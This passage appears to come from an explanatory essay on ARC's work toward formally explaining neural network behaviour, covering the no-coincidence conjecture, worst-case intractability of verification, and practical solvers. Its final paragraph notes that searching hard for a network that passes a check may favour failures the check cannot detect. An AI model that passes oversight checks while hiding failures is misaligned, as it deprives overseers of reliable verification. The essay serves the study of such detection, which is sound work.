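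Every trained agent has one fairly short explanation of this kind: the recipe that produced it. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself and used no outside data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce all its weights. But using this explanation means repeating the training, which would produce the same unreadable network. ARC currently guesses that useful advice might be a series of longer programs that run faster. It admits that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

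A counterexample to either conjecture would end the hope of a method guaranteed to work on every network. Dunbar and Aaronson suggest that if the no-coincidence conjecture is false, we should expect inscrutable circuits inside AI models. This seems too strong, because rare exceptions would refute the conjecture, and training might never produce them. Verifying a ReLU network is also intractable in the worst case, yet solvers settled all 186 aircraft collision-avoidance problems. Christiano accepts that a pathological example might interest only theorists, and expects methods that fail in the worst case to be useful in practice.

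How reassuring this is depends on how the agent was produced. A network trained only to be good at a task may have no particular tendency to be an exception. The risk is greater when developers search hard for a network that passes a particular check, because the search may favour failures the check can't detect, just as a search for multiples of 3 that pass the Fermat primality test favours Carmichael numbers.
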